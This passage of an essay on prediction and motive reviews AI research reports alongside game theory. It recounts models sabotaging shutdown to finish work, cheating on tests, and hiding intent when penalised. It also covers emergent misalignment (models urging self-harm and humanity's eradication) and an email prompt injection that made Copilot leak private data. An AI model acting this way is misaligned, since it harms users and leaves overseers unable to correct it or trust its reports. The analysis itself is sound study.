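Finding the correct forecast may be much harder. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know exactly how people will respond, including how much they will believe her. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a more general model of an economy, a correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

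A forecast that would fail if kept private can also succeed if made public. Palacio-Vera describes people who do whatever they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. If depositors fully believe an announcement that there will be a run, they will rush to withdraw their money. The forecast is then correct, but only because it is part of the explanation of the run.

Turnout in the example changes gradually with the forecast, but the defiant driver's behaviour changes abruptly. If he stops whenever the company puts the chance of a stop at 50 per cent or less, and drives on whenever it puts the chance higher, no forecast can be right. Scriven thought that elections could contain similar abrupt changes, for example if a candidate's supporters deserted him as soon as a forecast showed him winning.

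Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can deal with such jumps by choosing forecasts at random. Each morning the company could toss a coin to decide whether to announce 50 per cent or 50.1 per cent. The driver would then stop on about half of the mornings, so the forecasts would be almost exactly right on average. But they would be useless to a passenger who wanted to know in advance whether the train would stop that day.

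Perdomo proves that forecasts which are right on average in this way always exist, and that a forecaster can find them efficiently. But they may explain none of the variation in what happens. In his example, an event happens one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point less often if it is higher. Forecasts that hover around 50 per cent are right on average, but their average squared error is about 0.25. A forecast of zero makes the event rare and therefore easier to predict. The event still happens 1 per cent of the time, so the forecast is slightly too low, but its average squared error is only 0.01.

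### A motive for being unpredictable

The defiant driver wants to be unpredictable for its own sake, but people often have a more ordinary motive for being unpredictable. In the game of matching pennies, Ruth and Tom each put down a penny, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. Ruth wins Tom's penny if the coins match, and he wins hers if they don't. If she plays heads 60 per cent of the time, Tom can play tails every time and win about 60 of every 100 rounds. To be sure he can't exploit her choices, she has to play heads half the time, in no pattern he could detect. Tom has the same reason to be unpredictable to her. Game theorists call a plan to choose at random, with fixed probabilities, a *mixed strategy*.

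This explains why Ruth wants to be unpredictable, but not how she makes each choice. If Tom plays heads half the time, she can expect to do equally well with heads or tails. Her wish to win then gives her no reason to prefer either one in any round, or even to play each half the time. People also don't usually seem to toss a mental coin before they act.

*Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (Harsanyi, 1973) offered a solution now known as *purification*. Suppose that in each round Ruth has a taste for one side of the coin. Let *t* be the amount, in pennies, that she would pay to play heads instead of tails. This amount is tiny, is equally likely to be positive or negative, and varies independently from round to round. Tom has a similar taste, and neither knows the other's.

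If Tom plays heads exactly when his taste for heads is positive, Ruth has to treat his choice as a fair coin. Her expected winnings are

heads: ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0;

tails: ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1 = 0.

Her expected winnings are the same either way, so her taste decides, and she does best to play heads exactly when *t* is positive. This happens half the time, so Tom has to treat her choice as a fair coin toss too, and his own plan is also the best he can do. Neither of them chooses at random. To an outsider, their choices would look like tosses of two fair coins, but anyone who knew their tastes could predict every move.

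The tastes don't have to be evenly balanced. Suppose Ruth's taste for heads is equally likely to take any value from −0.04 to 0.06 of a penny, so she favours heads in 60 per cent of rounds. Tom's ranges from −0.05 to 0.05. If she always followed her taste, he could exploit her by playing tails. When neither can gain by changing plans, Tom plays heads about 49.75 per cent of the time, which makes heads worth 0.01 of a penny less to her than tails. She therefore plays heads only when her taste for it is greater than 0.01 of a penny, which is almost exactly half the time. Their wish to win keeps the proportions close to half, while their tastes determine each move. Harsanyi proved that the mixed strategies in almost all games with a limited number of options can arise in much the same way.

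This supports the view that acts seem wanton only because we don't know enough about them. Ruth's moves would pass any statistical test for randomness, yet each has a motive that determines it. Her taste for heads is like the driver's unsuspected passion for rivers, but much smaller. A forecaster who was wrong about half of her moves would therefore have no evidence that any of them was undetermined.

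However, Harsanyi's theorem shows only that such tastes could produce the behaviour, not that people have them. Ruth's record would look the same if an undetermined event in her brain caused each move. If we infer a taste for heads from her playing heads, we are again inventing a motive to fit the act. The model also takes the tastes as given, so it doesn't explain why she preferred heads in one round and tails in the next.

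The hidden factor can be something other than a motive. Greinecker and Podczeck (2015), in *Purification and roulette wheels*, show that a player's private information can determine her moves even if it has no bearing on what she stands to gain. Ruth might play heads whenever the last person she saw was wearing a hat. Someone who knew this could predict her moves just as reliably, but from a cause rather than a motive.

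### Changing an answer on purpose

A shifting taste could also explain why people answer the same question differently when asked twice, but this is less plausible if the questions come one after the other. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked people to choose between gambles, repeating some questions after a long gap and others in a row. They told people in advance that the questions in the second group would be repeated. *Deliberately Stochastic*, a later paper about such choices, reports that each question in that group was asked three times.

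A later review, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), reports that 71 per cent of participants gave different answers to the same question even when it was repeated in a row. They did so almost exclusively on hard questions, where neither option was clearly better. If these changes were mistakes, we would expect some on easy questions too. People who changed their answers when the repetitions were far apart also tended to change them when the repetitions came in a row.

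Many of the participants probably changed their answers deliberately. Someone who can't decide between two gambles might choose one twice and the other once, much as an investor spreads her money. Her motive would explain why her answers differed but not which gamble she chose first, so we could understand her motives completely and still be unable to predict her next answer. If some of the Dutch participants also spread their choices deliberately, this may have registered as inconsistency in the test of revealed preference.

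But not all such variation need have a motive. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to distinguish between three explanations of why people mix their choices. A liking for mixtures and an inability to rank the options each accounted for only a small proportion of the observations. Most fitted the third explanation, that people's choices vary from one occasion to the next. This doesn't identify the cause of the variation, which could be shifting tastes, noise in the brain or something else.

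### Predicting the result but not the moves

We can sometimes predict what an agent will achieve without being able to predict the actions it will take to get there. In his essay "Belief in Intelligence" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, imagines watching the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov play a much weaker opponent. Yudkowsky can't predict Kasparov's moves, because if he could, he would be able to play as well as Kasparov. Yet he confidently predicts that the game will end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won.

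This confidence doesn't come from Yudkowsky's guesses about the moves. Suppose he assigns a probability to each move Kasparov might make in each position, and a machine then picks moves at random with those probabilities. His predictions for the next move would be the same for the machine as for Kasparov, but he would expect the machine to play far worse. When Kasparov makes a move that Yudkowsky thought unlikely, it is usually because Kasparov has seen something that Yudkowsky missed, whereas the machine's unlikely moves are mostly blunders.

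Kasparov's win is predictable because he aims to win and adjusts his play to whatever his opponent does. A tiny difference early in the game may change every later move without changing the winner, so the moves can be as hard to predict as the numbers in the chaotic example even though the result is almost certain.

To predict that Kasparov will win, we need to know both what he wants and how well he plays compared with his opponent. We couldn't be so confident if he were letting a child win or playing someone as good as himself. A single move, like Alice's bet in the poker game, might fit opposite aims, so we need other evidence of what he wants.

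A passenger who knows that a train driver is skilled and wants to reach the terminus on time can predict when the train will arrive. The driver may stop on a bridge to look at the river, then make up the lost minutes. The prediction would still come true, and someone waiting at the terminus would never know that he had stopped.

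## What has been found when odd behaviour in AI systems was traced

The developer of a language model can repeat a run and change one thing at a time, whereas a railway company cannot rerun a morning to find out why its driver stopped. Developers and outside researchers have investigated several kinds of apparently pointless behaviour this way.

### The goblins

In 2025 ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, began mentioning goblins and gremlins in answers on unrelated subjects. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked for the words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and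 use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where most of it came from. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of the choices was "Nerdy". It added an instruction to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

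(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

If the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, OpenAI reasoned, the goblins would have been spread more evenly.

The instruction to be playful didn't mention goblins, so OpenAI looked at how it had trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a scoring procedure gives each of the model's outputs a number, the *reward signal*, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked.

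OpenAI had used this reward only with the Nerdy instruction, so it still had to explain why goblins appeared in other answers. It tracked mentions of goblins during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction. The company concluded that the habit had spread to other answers, which is not surprising because the model uses the same weights whichever personality the user chooses.

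OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some of the playful outputs that earn high scores mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. Developers then use some of its outputs as examples in further training, which strengthens the habit. The examples used to train the next model, GPT-5.5, contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

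OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction in Codex, its programming tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes this instruction, which told the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. The instruction changed the model's circumstances to compensate for a flaw in its constitution.

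The account explains why goblins were much more common with one personality than with the others, but not why the reward signal favoured them. Presumably it favoured playful language, but that doesn't explain why it favoured goblins in particular rather than, say, puns or wizards. If another trained model produced the scores, as is common, the answer may lie in that model's weights. The professor in *Erewhon* met the same difficulty when he asked about those who drive the driver.

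The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy is also incomplete. Mentions of goblins may have increased in both kinds of output because of something else in the training, such as the recycled examples. OpenAI could test this by training the same model twice, once without the Nerdy reward, but it doesn't report having done so. It also says that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Outsiders can't check any of this, because only the company has the training data and the reward signal. There is better evidence for the habit itself. *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes users who had noticed it themselves, including one who reported that the model kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins.

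### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though the answers should be identical when its weights are unchanged and an operator has turned off the randomness in how it picks its words.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines describe giving an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with the randomness off. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), which included the physicist's date of birth. The answers then gave his birthplace, 992 of them as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

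The explanation begins with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result slightly.

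The chips that run language models do many calculations at once, and these finish at unpredictable times. Many engineers believed this was why the order varied, but Thinking Machines showed that it was not the main cause. When its researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results agreed to the last digit.

The program added numbers in a different order depending on how busy the server was with other people's requests. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But if two possible next words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. The program then has a different text to continue, and the answers can become increasingly different.

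Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new program was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, its best version took 42 seconds to do what the standard program did in 26.

This is closer to a full explanation than anything researchers have achieved for a human act. Once the order of addition was fixed, the weights, the prompt and the machine allowed only one answer. The researchers also confirmed the cause by removing it. That cause was a circumstance rather than a motive, because the batch tipped a nearly even balance. The eight answers that gave "New York City" served no purpose that the other 992 did not.

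A user could not have discovered this from the conversation, because the cause lay in other people's requests to the service. Nor could they have predicted which answer they would get. The professor's phrase "unseen choir of influences" describes their position well. The experiment shows that variation which looks like chance can have a strict cause outside the agent, but it doesn't show that human choices between nearly equal options work the same way.

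### Insecure code

The order of addition was part of the model's circumstances, but in another much-studied case the cause is in the weights. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

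The questions did not ask for anything of the kind, and comparison models answered them differently. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Because all the models faced the same questions, the questions can't explain the difference. The professor would say that someone had miscalculated the man. This resembles the case of the clerk whose tablets made him gamble, but the evidence is better because the researchers decided which model got which training.

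The training still doesn't determine each answer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6 per cent of answers to a larger set of 48. The training explains why this model sometimes recommends crimes and the original model doesn't, but not why it recommends one on the third attempt and not on the fourth. When the same model gives different answers to one question, the difference usually comes from the random choice of words.

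Several teams have looked inside such models to see what the training changed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance can produce the effect, just as training on code can. They then used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, called *features*, and looked for those that had become more active. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly affected misalignment. One stood out, and they named it the "toxic persona". As *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains, this feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the model's original training text.

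Wang and colleagues tested whether the feature was a cause or only a symptom. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made those answers rarer. Biologists obtained the same kind of evidence when they altered the wiring of flies' brains and changed how straight the flies walked.

Misalignment can involve weakened patterns as well as strengthened ones. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, Tom Dupré la Tour examined the features that had become less active. The one that fell most was normally active at the start of every answer the model gave as an assistant. Restoring it brought the rate of misalignment below 1 per cent in all the models he tested. But suppressing features of this kind in the original model often did little to make it malicious, so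 they seem to protect against misalignment more than their absence causes it.

The malicious character may already be in the model before training on bad examples. Nadaf compared an ordinary model's internal activity as it processed identical text under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The difference in activity followed a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this pattern during later training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to none, while blocking randomly chosen patterns made no difference. Adding the pattern to the original model produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. However, these results come from one fairly small model. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the misaligned answers may have disappeared for that reason rather than because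 the block kept the effects of the training from spreading.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in a million documents of the kind used to train models. They found stories about villains and domination. Training a model on those documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but training it on questions and answers written from the same material did. Perhaps the stories only teach a model the character, and it must also be trained to answer as a villain before the character affects its other answers.

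Domingues and colleagues call the reason the effects of narrow training spread so widely "contested", with one group of researchers pointing to personas, another to the intentions that the examples imply, and a third to the training process itself. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* suggests that the training may also damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart, which would be a breakdown rather than a change of character.

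The measurements are disputed too. Domingues and colleagues point out that the reported rate depends on which questions researchers ask, which other model judges the answers and where they set the threshold. They tested eight models on thirteen sets of training examples and found that two models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. Nadaf failed to reproduce the original contrast between insecure and educational code. Training on the educational code produced misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, and training on the insecure code 1.8 to 5.2 per cent.

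*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that the cure depended largely on the length of the examples. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then well behaved again. This is a reason to check what similar cures depend on, including the one reported by Wang and colleagues, in which 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the effect of insecure code. It doesn't show that the effect is unreal, since narrow training produced misalignment in these experiments too.

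### Sorting the causes

The professor thought that anyone surprised by a driver must have misjudged either the driver or the influences on him. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt methods for studying accidents in fields such as aviation. They propose three headings for investigating harm caused by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers.

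*System factors* come from how developers built the agent, and include its training data and methods, its standing instructions, and the ordinary program code that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* come from the particular occasion, such as an unclear task, a tool that fails or a web page with false information. *Cognitive errors* are faults in how the agent handles the task, such as overlooking or misunderstanding something, choosing badly, or carrying out a good choice badly. These errors come last in the chain and result from system and contextual factors.

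Contextual factors are close to the professor's miscalculated influences, and most system factors to his miscalculated man. But Ezell and colleagues count the standing instructions as part of the system, because the developer writes them and they stay the same from one user to the next. In the terms used for the driver, these instructions are circumstances, because the model is told them. One example Ezell and colleagues give is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which in May 2025 began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to xAI, someone had changed its standing instructions. Users would have seen much the same thing as with the goblins, a subject that kept coming up for no apparent reason, but xAI could fix Grok by deleting a few lines from those instructions.

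Ezell and colleagues admit that their categories overlap. They mention the reward function, which belongs to the system but also expresses the goal of a particular task. A driver's wages are similar, since the railway company sets them to influence him. But wages influence the driver while he is driving, because he expects to receive them. The Nerdy reward had already changed the model's weights before any user saw a goblin, and by then only those changes remained.

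The third category has no counterpart in *Erewhon*. The professor goes straight from the causes to the act without asking whether the driver misread a signal or misunderstood his orders. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced an attack by OpenAI's agents on an outside company mainly to impossible tasks (a contextual factor) and the agents' wrong belief about how they would be scored (a cognitive error). Their investigation did not cover the origins of this conduct in training, which would be system factors.

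Investigators can use these categories only if someone has kept the records. Ezell and colleagues want developers to log all of an agent's inputs and outputs, every change to the system, and details of the tools the agent used. Public databases of AI incidents usually contain none of this. Developers may not keep it for long either, partly to protect their users' privacy. Anthropic, another AI company, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default at the time. The professor's full inventory of influences is therefore possible in principle for an AI system, but many of the records it requires may have been deleted.

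Without such records, investigators can't tell even very different errors apart. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private information. Based on public information, Ezell and colleagues say, Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for its user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The second looks more like a failure of loyalty than of understanding. Alice's bet in the poker game was ambiguous in the same way.

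### Whether these causes are motives

Ezell and colleagues use words such as "understanding" and "decision-making" to describe patterns in what an agent does, and say they don't assume it has a human-like mind. Their use of these words doesn't settle whether any of the causes found so far is a motive.

The batch on the server clearly isn't a motive, and the Nerdy reward isn't one either. Training on a score makes high-scoring outputs more likely, but it can do this without making the model want a high score. ChatGPT also had no score to gain by mentioning goblins when it answered a user. It was more like the driver who shuts off steam at the closed halt out of habit, although the timetable that gave him the habit no longer exists.

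The model could still have had a motive for mentioning goblins if it had been trying to mention them. Jane, who gouged the eyes out of a photograph, would probably have tried to get it back if someone had taken it from her. A similar test for the model would be to forbid goblins and see whether it found ways round the ban, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. As things stand, a goblin in an otherwise sensible answer is like the upward direction of Watts's finger. Both are details that the purpose of the act leaves open and that something other than a motive determines.

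Emergent misalignment is a more difficult case. Answers that recommend crimes and praise the end of humanity seem to come from someone who wishes people harm, and changing a single internal feature makes them more or less common. But researchers named that feature after the texts that activate it, which are quotations from real and fictional villains. An actor playing Iago can express hatred of Othello without hating anyone. The model may likewise be producing what a villain would say without having any aim that the answers serve. That distinction would be less reassuring if the model controlled a bank account and used it as a villain would.

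*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) makes the best experimental case that models have something like motives. The researchers asked five models, all from 2025 or earlier, to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models gave high ratings to tasks such as explaining computer code and low ratings to tasks such as counting from one to a billion. The ratings were fairly stable when the researchers asked again. In separate conversations, the researchers offered the models pairs of tasks, each pair twice, and told them to choose one task and do it. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. Telling a model that a task was futile lowered the model's rating of the task, made the model avoid it, and made its work shorter and worse.

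Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave "as if" they have motivation, and make no claim about inner experience. This is reasonable, but the results have a less interesting explanation. Models learn from text in which people call programming absorbing and counting tedious, and in which people who think a task is pointless do it badly. A model that reproduced these patterns would give matching ratings, choices and effort whether or not it wanted anything. The average correlations with performance were also modest, between 0.33 and 0.41.

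Whether these models have motives depends largely on how broadly we define "motive". If any stable internal state that guides choices counts, they probably do, but then the claim that all their acts have motives means little more than that their acts have causes. If a motive must be an aim that the agent pursues by other means when one fails, the evidence about goblins and birthplaces shows none, and the evidence about malicious answers is unclear.

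### Asking the model for its reasons

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what developers call a *chain of thought*. This reasoning may not explain why a model acted as it did. The experiments on choice blindness showed that people sincerely give false reasons, and models do something similar.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments in which Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions containing a pattern, for instance in the position of the right answer. The pattern swayed the models' answers to new questions, but their explanations never mentioned it. Later researchers put hints in the questions they gave to models trained to reason at length. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues found that such models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

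Some models do better. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a test of twelve open models, whose stated reasoning was faithful in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases. How a model had been trained mattered more than its size. Training that rewards only correct answers, and not an honest account of how the model reached them, apparently reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points.

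*Position* (2026) describes a way to check a stated reason. Suppose a railway company uses a model to decide on refunds, and the model's reasoning for granting one gives the train's 40-minute delay as the decisive fact. The company can change the delay to five minutes and run the model again with everything else unchanged. If it still grants the refund, the delay was not decisive. Nobody can do this properly with a human clerk, who would remember the first case. The check can expose a false reason, but passing it once doesn't prove the reason was complete.

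A model's stated reasoning is still useful evidence, particularly when it is incriminating. Ezell and colleagues mention OpenAI models that wrote about cheating on a test before they cheated. Some of the misaligned models that Wang and colleagues studied referred in their reasoning to a "bad boy" persona. An investigator learns much less from finding no such passage, especially if developers have penalised the model for writing about cheating. Ezell and colleagues report that strong pressure of this kind can lead models to hide what they are doing.

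Even if a model's written reasoning had been perfectly faithful, it would have left out the causes of the behaviour described here. A model might accurately write that a playful image would suit the user and then produce a goblin, but the conversation would contain no record of the reward signal that had favoured goblins months earlier, or of how many other people were using the server. Spinoza's drunken man likewise knew what he was saying but not what caused him to say it.

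## Whether AI errors show a wrong aim or mere scatter, and what can be forecast

The goblins were easy to recognise as a habit because ChatGPT kept mentioning them. Many of a language model's errors don't recur like this. With the same weights and prompt, the model gets a question wrong on one attempt and right on the next. An error that comes back every time may suggest a wrong aim or a fixed false belief, while one that comes and goes can make it seem that the model had no aim at all.

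### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is of each kind. Many people who worry about advanced AI fear a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues thought that such a system might instead fail by being a "hot mess", whose mistakes serve no goal. They put the same question to a model many times and split its average error into two parts:

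error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far the individual answers stray from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose a question has four options and A is right. We can write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared error is the sum of the squared differences between an answer's numbers and these, which is 0 for the right answer and 1 + 1 = 2 for any wrong one.

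A model that always chooses B has an error of 2. Its average answer is also B, so all of the error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0.

A model that guesses evenly has an average answer of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so

bias² = (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75.

It is wrong three-quarters of the time, so its error is ¾ × 2 = 1.5. Half of that error, 0.75, is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

Now take a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise always chooses B. Its average answer is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), so

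bias² = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

Its error is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which leaves 0.18 for variance. Its error-incoherence is 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9.

| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Never A; B, C and D equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All four equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise always B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
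| A 90% of the time, otherwise B, C and D equally often | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |

The model that chooses B whenever it is wrong scores far higher on error-incoherence than the model that guesses, even though its mistakes are all the same. This is because the measure compares each answer with the average of all the answers, including the right ones, so a rare mistake counts as scatter even if it never varies. If a model is right a proportion *p* of the time and otherwise always chooses B, its error is 2(1 − *p*) and its bias² is 2(1 − *p*)², so its error-incoherence is *p*. On such a question, a model that becomes more accurate also becomes more "incoherent", although its remaining errors are as uniform as before.

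### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing faulty software, and answering questions about how the model would behave if, for example, someone proposed disconnecting it. They normally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten sets of sample questions in the prompt and took three answers with each set.

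Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. Those questions were also harder, so they also split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. They found a similar result in the software repairs when they counted the model's actions.

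Raising the reasoning allowance, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model but Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more, as expected, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of answers. But an agent usually can't average its actions this way once it has deleted a file or sent an email.

The results on model size are mixed. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were more accurate. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger of these models ended up closer to that point, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so variance made up more of the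 remaining error.

### Criticism of the measure

The first version of the paper called the measure "incoherence". The forum writer RobertM objected to this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is one whose actions don't fit together. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly "incoherent", but it almost never goes wrong and could still pursue a harmful goal. The measure also counts a rock as perfectly coherent, because its response to everything is the same.

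He also thought the summary emphasised the wrong results on size, since in most experiments coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues later reanalysed the raw data from the original experiments in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) and found that most of the usual measures of consistency showed the opposite trend.

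RobertM's most important objection is to drawing conclusions about far more capable systems from these experiments. In the curved-surface experiment, small models had a large bias because they could not follow the procedure, not because they had a different aim. A future system might also hide a harmful aim during testing, when its errors could look scattered and innocent.

One commenter defended the inference by arguing that a very capable system with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it and have no reason to vary, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures in capable systems would then be some evidence against a wrong goal. I think the argument is sound, but it depends on measuring the right kind of consistency, and the worked example shows that a high score can come from one uniform mistake. Another commenter pointed out that varying can be the best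 strategy. Ruth's play in matching pennies would look incoherent to anyone who treated her changes as noise.

The finding about long reasoning faces a separate objection. A short argument may make only one or two of the four options look plausible, whereas a page of reasoning can often make a case for any of them. If so, longer answers would vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing answers to the same question does not rule this out, since it removes differences in difficulty between questions but not differences in what short and long arguments can support. The correlation would still be real and could help someone decide which answers to check, but it would show little about the models.

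In a reply under RobertM's post, the researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated the implications in some of their writing, especially for superintelligence. They said they had studied only whether a model's errors are consistent across separate attempts, not how few errors it makes or whether its errors within one attempt are consistent with each other. They promised to revise the paper and its accompanying blog post.

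The later versions use the term "error-incoherence", and Hägele and colleagues now describe its relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". They still suggest in the revised summary that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

### Scatter, causes and motives

Answers can scatter between runs even if every run has a cause. Hägele and colleagues gave each run a different seed, the number a computer uses to generate its "random" choices. Fixing the seed makes these choices repeatable, just as fixing the order of addition made the answers about Richard Feynman repeatable. Each of the 30 answers to a question can therefore presumably be fully explained by the weights, the prompt, the seed and the machine's arithmetic, and the answers differ because some of these factors differ.

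Scatter also doesn't show that a run lacked a motive. The blog post's example of an incoherent failure is an AI system that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. This is much like the driver who stops his train to look at the river. If the system does this in one run out of a thousand, nearly all of its error will be variance. But in that run it may have wanted to read the poetry, and might have looked for another copy if someone had taken the first one away. The measure compares runs with one another, whereas a motive, if there is one, operates within a run, so thirty runs could each pursue a different aim steadily from beginning to end.

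Consistent error doesn't show a motive either. The driver who stops at the closed halt out of habit doesn't want to stop there. A model that always gives the wrong date for a battle has a large bias on that question, but the obvious explanation is that it learned the wrong date.

Some scatter has ordinary causes. During a long task, an early instruction may lose its influence on what the model does thousands of words later. An investigator could test this by repeating the instruction just before the point where the model went wrong. If the error disappears, we need not suppose that the model had acquired a different aim.

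Graham and colleagues discuss two other reasons why a perfectly coherent agent might give conflicting answers. One is that the question may be ambiguous. In one experiment, models told to allow themselves to be shut down often sabotaged the shutdown to finish their work. The sabotage, which looked like self-preservation, largely disappeared when other researchers made clear that shutting down took priority over the work.

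The other reason is indifference. When researchers made models choose between saving the lives of people from different countries, the models seemed to have a probabilistic preference for some nations over others. When a later experiment also allowed a neutral answer, GPT-4o gave it in every comparison. Its earlier choices may have been arbitrary rather than expressions of a preference.

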